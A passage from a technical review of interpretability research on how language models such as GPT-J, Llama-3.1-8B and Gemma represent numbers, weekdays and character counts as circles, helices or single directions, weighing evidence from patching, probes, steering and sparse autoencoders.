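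The researchers modelled the activation at the token for a number a as a helix, a weighted combination of nine functions:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with period 10 represents the units digit, and the one with period 100 completes one turn each time the number increases by 100. The "circle" with period 2 is a single direction, because its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and its sine is zero for every whole number. The fitted code for a number therefore contains both planes and single directions.

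For each test, they took a prompt a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a different number, a. They measured the increase in the logit of the new answer, a + b, and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts that the model could answer. They compared the helix with the real activation for a, its top nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest effect of each at any layer of GPT-J, as a share of the real activation's largest effect.

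| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the straight line added little to what the circles achieved alone.

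This comparison with principal components is fairer than the one for weekdays because each alternative replaces the whole activation. It is also a demanding test for the helix. The prompts are identical before the token for a, so the activation there depends only on a. The top nine components then capture at least as much of its variance as any other nine-dimensional fit, including the helix. The helix still affected sums more, so it must have kept parts of the activation that matter for addition even though they vary less.

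Nine principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. GPT-J therefore probably also represents numbers in other ways that some tasks depend on.

Further controls support the result for addition. The helix still did better than principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect, so nine flexible functions are not enough without the right order. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation, a test of necessity that the weekday study lacks, harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

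The researchers tried every combination of one to four periods, but they always kept or removed a period's cosine and sine together. The study therefore shows that the circles matter as planes, but it doesn't compare the axes within each plane. Period 2 is an exception because it has only one direction to test.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined why a model might use circles rather than a line. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number activations very well (R² of 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding positions along the line and choosing the nearest number, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error along a line can turn one number into its neighbour, which may be why Levy and Geva's single direction rarely produced an exact number.

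The pattern of GPT-J's mistakes matches the circles. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was off by exactly ten in 74% of cases. Such an answer has the right position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the wrong position only on the circle with period 100.

The researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs use it to raise the logit of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect at the last token. Llama's MLPs, unlike GPT-J's, multiply two sets of neuron values together, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may let the model use other methods as well.

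At the level of neurons, the results resemble those from the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most for addition and modelled each one's input as a straight-line term plus terms of the form

cos(2π(t − d)/T)

where t is a, b or a + b, and d is a fixed shift for that neuron and period. Each such term is the component of a point on the circle along a single direction, and d sets the direction's angle. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

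So individual neurons in GPT-J seem to read single directions, even though the interventions act on whole planes. If the shifts are spread evenly around each circle, as in the small pizza networks, the neurons together use the whole plane. If the shifts cluster around a few values, the model has preferred axes that patching the whole circle would not reveal. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, so their experiments don't show which is the case.

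## Learned subspaces and the place where the answer is computed

Engels and colleagues changed the day at the token where it appears in the question, but the model works out its answer at the last token. The circle at the day's token may play no part in that addition. Feucht and colleagues looked for the layer where Llama-3.1-8B adds a number of months to a starting month. At that layer they found ordinary base-10 addition instead of a rotation around the year.

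### Where the month meets the offset

The experiments covered months, weekdays, times on the 24-hour clock and plain sums such as "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the answer as a causal hypothesis predicts. They trained separate subspaces at the last token for the start, the offset and the answer, after every attention and MLP step. Patching whole activations suggested that the offset reaches the last token at layer 15 and the starting day or month follows by layer 18.

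The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches that produce the predicted answer, before and after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just before this MLP, a patch can replace either the month or the offset without changing the other. Just after it, IIA for the starting month is about 80 points lower, and a patch can replace the finished answer. Most of the combining of month and offset therefore happens in this one MLP. In plain sums, the two numbers are hard to separate even before the MLP, so some of the combining may happen earlier.

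These runs also come closest to directly testing one direction against several, because Feucht and colleagues trained subspaces of every size from one dimension to eight. They plot the results for one and two dimensions as curves but print figures only for the best size, which was eight for every weekday and month variable. This is weak evidence that the extra dimensions matter, because an eight-dimensional subspace can contain any smaller one, so training should make it at least as good. The drop in IIA with only one or two dimensions would be better evidence, but the printed figures don't show it. For hours and plain sums, eight dimensions were not enough to pass 90%, and they extended the search to sixteen.

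### No circle for the answer yet

If Llama computed the answer by rotating a point around the circle of months, a circle for the answer should appear as soon as the answer does. Feucht and colleagues tested this with the circular probes that Engels and colleagues introduced. At the month's token, the probes detected the circle across layers. At the last token, they detected no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although DAS could already patch the answer after layer 18.

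The missing circle is suggestive, but these probes search only the top five principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the answer's circle only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. The probes could miss a faint circle in Llama's layer 18 in the same way. Patching between different tasks gives stronger evidence.

### A sum of fourteen

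If layer 18 performs ordinary addition, it should represent 14 for both "six months after August" (August is the eighth month) and "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching in both directions between the two kinds of prompt, within the combined DAS subspaces of the two tasks.

A patch from "6+8=" into a months prompt should produce February, since 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, the model turned the patched-in sum into the predicted month, weekday or hour in at least 40% of cases on each of the three calendar tasks. On the months task, it succeeded about as often as it answers ordinary prompts correctly.

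In the other direction, a patch from "six months after August" into a plain sum should make the model output 14. Across all months prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The patch never raised the probability of a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar sums are always small, so the model doesn't have to represent a hundreds digit for them.

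Prompts with different sums but the same answer are the most telling. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but Llama gave different numbers for them after the patch. Layer 18 therefore holds the sum before it wraps around the year. Even on months prompts that Llama answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

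Llama's ordinary mistakes also suggest that it doesn't compute the answer by rotation, at least for months. A rotation would treat four months after January and four months after November alike. For offsets of up to twelve months, the published accuracies imply that Llama got all 66 prompts right when the answer fell in the same year, but only about two thirds of the 78 that crossed into the next. The gap for weekdays is small. For offsets of up to seven days, Llama got 20 of 21 prompts right within the week and 25 of 28 across its end, if the week starts on Monday. Most of the weekday failures come from longer offsets.

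Weekdays give the least consistent results across the experiments. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday prompts into sums, the results fitted a numbering in which Monday is 5, not 1. In a later steering experiment, numbering Saturday as 0 worked best. They suspect that weekdays have no standard numbering in text, and they "do not claim to understand" how Llama numbers them.

These findings are consistent with the earlier patching results on the weekday circle. Later layers can use the circle at the day's token to identify the day, convert it to a number, and do the arithmetic on that number. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February. The answer's circle appears within a few layers of the sum, so it could be part of that conversion or just its result.

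### Number planes

Llama represents the 14 as a position on each of several circles, rather than on a line. Each circle has its own plane and a different period. On the circle with period T, the number n is at 360n/T degrees, less any complete turns. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work by the research company Goodfire, compares this to splitting one sum into several small ones that the model solves in parallel. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 14.

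| Period | 14 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 252° | 72° | 36° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 28.8° | 14.4° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 14.4° | 7.2° |
| 12, for comparison | 60° | 60° + 60° | 60° |

Patching could distinguish the two accounts because 14 and 2 fall at the same point on a circle of twelve months but at different points on all of Llama's number circles except the one with period 2 (last row).

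As in GPT-J's helix, each period needs a plane except period 2, which needs only one direction because its sine is zero for every whole number.

The small circles help separate close answers, as the extra frequencies did in the networks trained on modular addition. Suppose later layers score each candidate answer by adding the cosines of its angular errors, with all circles the same size. The right answer scores 1 on each circle. An answer that is off by one scores 0.81 at period 10, 0.31 at period 5 and −1 at period 2. Its total is 0.81 against the right answer's 1 with the period-10 circle alone, and 0.12 against 3 with all three circles.

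Feucht and colleagues found the circles by training linear probes on plain sums, one for the sine and one for the cosine at every period from 1 to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal at longer periods was strong but diffuse, and the researchers included 50 and 100 partly because these suit a base-10 system. Without retraining, the probes showed the same circles in the months, weekdays and hours tasks.

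For weekdays, only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 overlapped enough with the DAS subspace to be worth steering. Together they determine only the last digit of the sum, and Llama must use more than that. With Monday as 1, sums of 4 and 14 end in the same digit but stand for Thursday and Sunday. Three prompts have a sum of 4 and seven have a sum of 14, so if Llama used only the last digit, it would have to get all three or all seven wrong. It made only one mistake on sums up to 7 and six on sums from 8 to 14. Some other signal, perhaps a weak circle of period 20 or a trace of the starting day, must separate sums that share a last digit.

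The periods may also explain part of the IIA table. Periods 2, 5 and 10 take up five dimensions, which fit within the eight that DAS had for weekdays. The months task also uses periods 20 and 50, which brings the total to nine, one more than DAS had. IIA for the answer was lower on the months task, at 85.2%.

### Steering the sum

To test whether the circles affect the answer, Feucht and colleagues rotated them to the angles that represent a different sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so the answer is July. Rotating every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over prompts, this steering made the intended answer more probable in all four tasks, but the results varied by prompt. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

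The steering also required the experimenters to multiply the radius of each circle by ten, and Goodfire concedes that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete". A specific wrong month is still hard to produce by disruption alone, so the result is good evidence that later layers respond to these angles. It is much weaker evidence that the circles alone determine the answer at their natural size.

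By contrast, patching the DAS subspace replaced the weekday answer in 98.3% of cases without amplification. The subspace therefore probably carries something that the probe planes miss. Either it includes information besides these circles, or the probes' directions, which were chosen to predict sines and cosines, differ somewhat from those that later layers use.

Like the patches on GPT-J's helix, this steering tests each plane as a whole, and parity is the only single direction it isolates.

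### Twenty-eight neurons that write to the planes

The neurons in layer 18 show how separate directions can produce a point in a plane. Each neuron in Llama's MLP has three weight vectors. Two of them, the gate vector g and the up vector u, read from the activation h, and the third, d, is the direction in which the neuron writes:

output = Σ SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by how much of their write direction lay inside the DAS subspace for the answer. They kept a neuron if the part inside was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole direction, a threshold they set by eye. For plain sums, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. For the months task, 16 passed, and for the weekdays task, 15, all of them among the 28.

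These neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose response has period 5 as the sum increases also writes to the plane with period 5. Each neuron has only one write direction, so it can only push the point back and forth along one line. The pushes from all the neurons in a group add up to move the point to the right position.

An idealised group of three neurons, with write directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the period-5 plane, shows how neurons can jointly produce a target direction. For a sum of 14, the target is 288 degrees, or (0.31, −0.95). Each neuron's strength is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the target, which gives 0.31, −0.98 and 0.67. The three contributions add up to (0.46, −1.43), which is the target direction at one and a half times the length. Without the second neuron, the total would point to about 267 degrees. That is nearer to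 288 than to any other multiple of 72, so the group would still indicate the right remainder. Removing a whole axis of the plane would do more harm, because it would affect every neuron's contribution. Llama's actual group for period 5 has six neurons.

Getting those strengths right requires multiplying the two inputs' coordinates, as in the networks trained only on modular addition, and the product of the gate and up terms can do this. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate vector reads mainly one input and the up vector mainly the other. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the gate vector responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the up vector responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. In the rest, both vectors read both inputs.

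Feucht and colleagues then set parts of the layer to zero. The calendar rows below cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

In the control, shown in the second column of figures, removing the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons did far less damage than removing these 28, so the damage does not come simply from disturbing the layer. Most of the extra errors in plain sums involved two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold left out some neurons with long periods. The last two columns show that accuracy without the 28 neurons was still well above chance on every task, so other neurons or layers must contribute.

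Two of the 28 neurons write in almost exactly opposite directions, one for odd sums and one for even sums. In a separate experiment, setting only these two to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as the simple score above would predict for a model that had lost its period-2 direction.

In terms of the four hypotheses, the number planes are a case of joint reading built from single directions, as in the small pizza networks. However, the evidence concerns planes for numbers, and it counts against the idea that the addition happens in the plane of months or weekdays.

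### How common the periods are

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and warn that its mechanism may not generalise, but the same periods appear in other models. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, treated various language models' representations of number tokens as signals that vary with the number, and measured how much of each signal repeats at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 across models, including transformers and linear recurrent networks, which process text with a running state instead of attention. They attribute this to shared training data and tokenisation, and compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

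They also proved that a peak at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder after division by T. Models with similar peaks differed widely in how well such probes worked. For example, if a model stored only the cosine at period 5, the signal would still peak there, but numbers with remainders 1 and 4 would get the same value. A peak therefore doesn't show whether a model has a whole plane or a single direction, let alone whether the model uses it for addition.

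### A circle of dates that the model seems not to need

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reaches a more radical conclusion about circles that probes find. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd (the answer is 99). The model got 42% right. They trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the 365-day year, and at layer 1 it reached an R² of 0.98. They then compared the effect of removing the probe's plane with that of removing other subspaces at the same layer.

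| Subspace removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The probe's sine and cosine plane | 0.6 |
| Four random dimensions, on average | 0.04 |
| Top four principal components | 18.5 |
| Learned subspace, two dimensions | 38 |
| Learned subspace, four dimensions | 42 |

The four-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy from 42% to zero. Subspaces trained in the same way had similar effects in three other models, reducing accuracy to zero in two and from 51% to 6% in the third. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads dates from a plane that the model doesn't compute with.

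They call the learned subspace a DAS subspace, but ordinary DAS copies a value from one prompt to another and rewards the answer that the copied value should produce. They instead removed a candidate subspace and adjusted it to make the right answer as unlikely as possible. (One passage describes the training as minimising the loss, but the negative loss values in the training results and the collapse in accuracy fit only maximising it.) This method finds a subspace whose removal does damage. They didn't test whether swapping March for May in the subspace changes the answer by 61 days, so the experiment doesn't show that it carries dates or durations.

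Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the average angle between the probe's plane and the learned subspace, about 88 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is what chance produces. Two random subspaces of k dimensions meet at an average angle of roughly

arccos √(k / 2304)

which is 88.3 degrees for two dimensions and 87.6 for four. The study uses these values as its baseline and claims only that the probe's plane is no closer to the learned subspace than a random one. But any small subspace unrelated to the probe would give the same result, including one that merely disrupts the model. The angle adds little to the ablations.

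### What the learned subspace removes

Several details suggest that disruption accounts for part of the effect. After the four-dimensional subspace was removed, none of the model's answers began with a whole number, whereas a model that had lost only the dates should still guess one. The removal also shortened the activation by about 19%, compared with 4% for random subspaces of the same dimension, so the random controls changed the activation much less. Removing the top four principal components, which were not trained to do damage, caused an 18.5-point drop, which indicates how much damage a large but untargeted removal can do.

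The effect of removing the subspace is, however, fairly specific to questions like the ones used in training. Removal left accuracy unchanged on 160 arithmetic and counting prompts, but lowered it by 10 points on 80 questions about how many items remain after some are taken away. The effect is less specific to the subject of the training questions. On date comparisons with different wording, removal reduced accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5% instead of eliminating it. Five training runs with different random starts found closely related four-dimensional subspaces.

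The choice of layer limits both halves of the comparison. Fadnavis and colleagues intervened at layer 1 because the probe worked well there. When they traced which layers affected the answer, layer 24 had the largest effect and layer 1 had one of the smallest. According to their implementation notes, they also removed the probe's plane at the position just before the answer. If they ablated only that position, the dates remained intact at their own tokens, and attention could still copy them from there in later layers. Removing the plane would then do little harm even if the model relied heavily on the circle at the date tokens. By contrast, removing the fitted helix from GPT-J at a number's own token seriously harmed addition.

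### The figure of fifty-nine

The claim that bears most directly on subspaces and single directions is that the four learned directions are 59 times "super-additive". Fadnavis and colleagues computed this from the loss on 200 prompts. Removing each direction alone raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.51, and the four increases add up to 1.16. Removing all four together raised it by 68.8. The ratio is

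68.8 / 1.16 ≈ 59

They take this to mean that the four directions form one cooperative unit. The number depends heavily on using loss as the score. A model that forgot the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a loss of about 5.9, treating each duration as one token. Guessing evenly among all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give about 12.5. An increase of 68.8 means the model became extremely confident in something else, and the ratio mostly measures that confidence.

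The ratio is much smaller when measured by accuracy. Removing only the strongest direction reduced accuracy by 53%, which must be a relative reduction if the model started near 42%. Removing all four directions reduced accuracy by less than twice as much.

The ratio also depends on the choice of axes. Training determines the four-dimensional subspace, but not a particular set of four perpendicular directions within it. Rotating the directions within the subspace would leave the 68.8 unchanged but would generally change the four single effects.

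Even so, the gap between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects is too large to come only from the way loss is calculated. Removing the three strongest directions together raised the loss by 3.0. Removing the fourth as well brought the increase to 68.8, though removing it alone had raised the loss by only 0.08. Some nonlinear step in the later layers must respond to the combination of directions.

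Removing all four directions has a huge effect, even though removing any single one has a small effect. This pattern doesn't require the later layers to use the four coordinates jointly. If they needed all four, removing any one should do most of the damage. The pattern fits redundancy better, where each direction can partly replace the others. It also fits a threshold beyond which the activation no longer resembles anything the later layers normally receive. Distinguishing these explanations would require restoring the directions one at a time or patching them with values from other dates.

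The nature of the date task also makes it limited evidence about weekdays. Counting the days between two dates requires subtraction across months of unequal length, and the result is a number of days rather than a position in the year. A model could ignore the circle of dates for this task and still use a circle of weekdays to count forward from Monday.

Fadnavis and colleagues report signs that some attention heads compare dates by their distance. In 24 heads, the match between two dates was unusually strong or weak at particular separations, clustered around 30 and 61 days, or about one and two months. Removing the ten most important heads lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Comparing two positions on a circle by their difference requires both coordinates of each position, as addition does, so these heads may read both coordinates of a circle of dates together, in the probe's plane or in another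 one.

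## Reading the circle as many single directions

The case for single directions starts from the fact that a model can use a circle even if none of its neurons takes in both coordinates. In the small pizza networks, each neuron reads one direction, and in Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron that writes to the number planes writes along one line. In its strongest form, the claim is that a list of directions, with the strength of each and its effect on later layers, describes the circle completely, and that the plane is only the space these directions span. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such lists automatically.

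### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

An SAE approximates an activation x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, and zᵢ is its strength, which can't be negative. Training reduces the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one input.

Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around one circle. With two dictionary elements, both had to be active at every point. Two directions with non-negative strengths can reach only the wedge between them, so the SAE used its bias b to shift the circle into that wedge. For example, if the directions are the horizontal and vertical axes and b is (−1, −1), the strengths at angle θ are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, and their sum averages 2.

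With ten elements, b was close to zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active at each point. This arrangement has a lower penalty. If the ten directions are evenly spaced, two neighbours can produce any point between them with strengths that add up to at most 1.05, about half the penalty of the two-element solution. Training therefore favours many local directions over two axes, although two axes reconstruct the circle perfectly.

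Engels and colleagues note that nothing makes one set of ten directions more natural than another. The number of directions is also arbitrary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 elements on the same kind of circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs and reached a slightly lower loss, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of elements. In one of their simulations, a single common feature manifold (a curve or surface on which a concept's values lie) took up so much of an SAE with 100 million elements that the SAE found only 3 million features.

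Single directions should suit weekday activations better than they suit this toy circle. Weekday activations cluster around seven points, giving a dictionary seven obvious directions to learn. They also vary in distance from the centre, and when Michaud and colleagues added such variation to their toy data, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that an element's threshold is a length, so the range of angles it covers depends on the radius. A threshold of 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of the element's direction at radius 1, 63 degrees at radius 2, and nothing at radius 0.5.

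### Finding circles by grouping directions

If an SAE has split a circle into many directions, grouping those directions should recover the circle. Engels and colleagues first checked this on toy data with two circles in perpendicular planes. Clustering the SAE's directions by the angles between them correctly separated the two planes.

They then sorted the roughly 25,000 elements of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters and inspected plots of about 500 of the clusters by eye. The circles for days, months and years were the most interesting.

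Mistral 7B's dictionary of 65,536 elements was too large for that method, so Engels and colleagues linked each element to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 connected groups. They inspected about 2,000 and found the weekday and month circles again, but no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible feature. The Mistral circles also had entries between the named values, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

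Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few cases. Such features may be rare or need more than two dimensions, or the clustering or the people reading the plots may have missed them. The similarity cutoff of 0.5 could also hide some circles. If seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and stay connected. With five directions the similarity is 0.31, and with two perpendicular axes it is zero, so the clustering separates them. The method therefore finds a circle only if the SAE has split it into enough directions, which makes the low count weak evidence that circles are rare.

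The weekday group did prove useful as a plane, since it was the one that Engels and colleagues used to redirect Mistral's answers.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two descriptions in the most detail. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, a task that doesn't involve the calendar. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

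The model represents the character count as a curve that twists through about six dimensions. The curve has two ends because a count doesn't wrap around, whereas weekdays form a closed circle in a plane. The study is relevant because the same activations can be described either as a set of directions or as one curve.

In the first description, ten dictionary features track the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

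Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

A linear probe along one direction also predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about five characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, had the same error. Probe accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the curve to a line, so evidence for the curve has to come from the shape of the activations and how later layers use them.

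The interventions used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit. To make the model treat the line as having c characters, the researchers changed the activation to

h* = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the line-breaking decision. In a separate test, they set the leading components of the count to zero in one early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the correct next token was a line break.

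Later in the model, two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in the representation of the number of characters remaining. Removing or replacing those two dimensions had similarly specific effects.

Both descriptions predict these results, because adding μ_c moves the activation along the curve and also switches on the features for count c. The interventions show that the model uses the count, but they aren't evidence for one description over the other.

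### What each description explains

The features were better for discovering the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they had not separated the current count from the line width, or expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. The features revealed both facts. They also cover steps for which the researchers have no curve, such as planning to say "aluminum".

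The curve explains more simply how the model compares the count with the width. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token's activation and one from the earlier token's. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width probes never exceeded about 0.25. After one head's weights were applied, the similarity reached almost 1 for pairs where the width was slightly larger than the count. The head in effect shifts one curve along the other by a fixed offset, so it responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

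A single direction could not do this. If the count i and the width k were each a length along a line, the score would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both and has no peak where they nearly match. With a circle, the score could be

cos ω(k − i − ε)

for some frequency ω, and it would peak when the width exceeds the count by ε. The real curve is more complicated, but the reason for having several dimensions is the same. This is good evidence for joint reading in a task that models learn from ordinary text, because no single coordinate of the count determines the score.

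One can still write the score as a sum over pairs of count features and width features. With ten of each, that takes a table of 100 numbers. The table is correct, but it doesn't show that all its entries come from one shift. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

One such head's output lies almost on a line, so it can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. From this geometry, they predicted that the model must have more heads with other offsets, and they found them. Together, the heads' outputs form a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant values.

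### Do the directions belong to the model?

If single directions are the model's own units, different dictionaries should contain the same ones. This largely holds for character counts, where Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line naturally anchors the features. A circle has no such end point, although the seven days of the week might anchor the directions instead.

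In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly by training five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studying weekdays, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. Individual directions matched poorly between SAEs, which divided each concept's shape differently. But each SAE's features for a given concept, taken together, gave coordinates very similar to those from the other SAEs.

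The weekday results partly support the single-direction reading. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the week and recorded the most active SAE feature at each one. Different features were most active for different days, but the boundaries between them depended on the type of SAE. One type divided the space into wedges by angle, and another separated the days with straight cuts. These boundaries reflect assumptions built into the SAE, so they can't show how Llama itself separates the days.

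Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the shape, and all of them are active everywhere on it.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own region.
- In dilution, many overlapping features cover each region.

The toy SAE with two elements is a case of capture. The researchers tested which pattern Llama's SAEs follow by rebuilding each shape from a growing number of features. The fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape needed, so they classify the SAEs as diluted. But this result is an average over many concepts, and the weekday features could be closer to shattering than the others.

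They also question the clustering method that had found the weekday circle. For days, colours and temperatures, they took the top three features of each and tested whether five measures of similarity could sort the nine features correctly. Cosine similarity failed. The best measures used which features are active together, including a model of the form

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two features tend to be active together once the others are taken into account, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Features for different days should exclude each other, even if their directions are far apart.

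Nine features are a small test, and mutual exclusion is not specific to circles, since seven unrelated labels would exclude each other just as strongly. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check whether a group's activity has few dimensions. Cosine similarity can still work, as it did for GPT-2 and Mistral, when an SAE has divided a circle finely enough for neighbouring directions to be close.

Cross-layer transcoders give a similar result for the days of the week. These dictionaries take the activation at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, on questions such as "What day is three days after Monday?", the average transcoder activities for the seven answers form a circle in calendar order. The gaps between neighbouring days range from about 9% to 28% of the loop, compared with 5% to 25% in the raw activations, so neither circle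 is evenly spaced.

After the overall average is subtracted, the transcoder's features have positive cosine similarities for neighbouring days and negative ones for all other pairs. The idealised week has the same pattern, whereas seven unrelated labels would give −0.17 for every pair. The raw activations follow the pattern less closely, partly because Friday, Saturday and Sunday resemble one another. Without the subtraction, the transcoder's advantage looks much larger than it is.

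The circle is unsurprising because the features in this test came from multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant. If no nonlinear step followed, that operation turns almost any loop into another loop. The result shows that the list of features preserves the calendar order, but not that Gemma uses either the list or the loop.

### Half Monday and half Wednesday

A given change to the activation has the same effect whether it is described in terms of a whole subspace or many single directions, because the model receives the same numbers either way. But the two descriptions can lead a researcher to expect different results, especially for activations that ordinary text doesn't produce.

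Suppose a researcher sets the representation in the plane to the midpoint between Monday's and Wednesday's points on the prompt "Two days from Monday is". In the idealised week, this midpoint is (0.39, 0.49), which lies exactly in Tuesday's direction at 0.62 of the normal radius. A model that reads the angle should therefore answer Thursday, while a model that treats the days as independent features should give a mixture of Wednesday and Friday.

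Engels and colleagues tested a grid of angles and radii in Mistral that includes points very close to this one. Mistral's answers at those points followed the angle, which favours Thursday.

A defender of single directions can reply that the list should be recomputed after the intervention. The new point has a component of 0.62 along Tuesday's direction and only 0.39 along Monday's and Wednesday's. If the model picks the day with the largest component, it also answers Thursday. This reply works, but the defender can no longer treat the days as independent, because the prediction now depends on Tuesday's direction lying between the other two, which is information about the plane.

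Mixing the full activations instead of only their points in the plane could give a different result, because the higher-frequency circles also encode the day. If their radii are a half and a third of the main circle's, and later layers compare days by dot products over all three planes, Tuesday scores 0.47 and Monday and Wednesday each score 0.49. The two expected outcomes then have nearly equal scores, so a researcher would need to run the test both in the plane and on the full activation.

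## Moving an activation around the circle

Text normally names a specific day, so a point halfway between two days on the circle is an unusual input. Moving an activation to such in-between points shows whether the circle works like a dial. If it does, a point a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday would mean something slightly later than Monday, and the output would shift slightly. If later layers only identify which of the seven days is present, the same move would change almost nothing, and the output would switch only near the halfway point.

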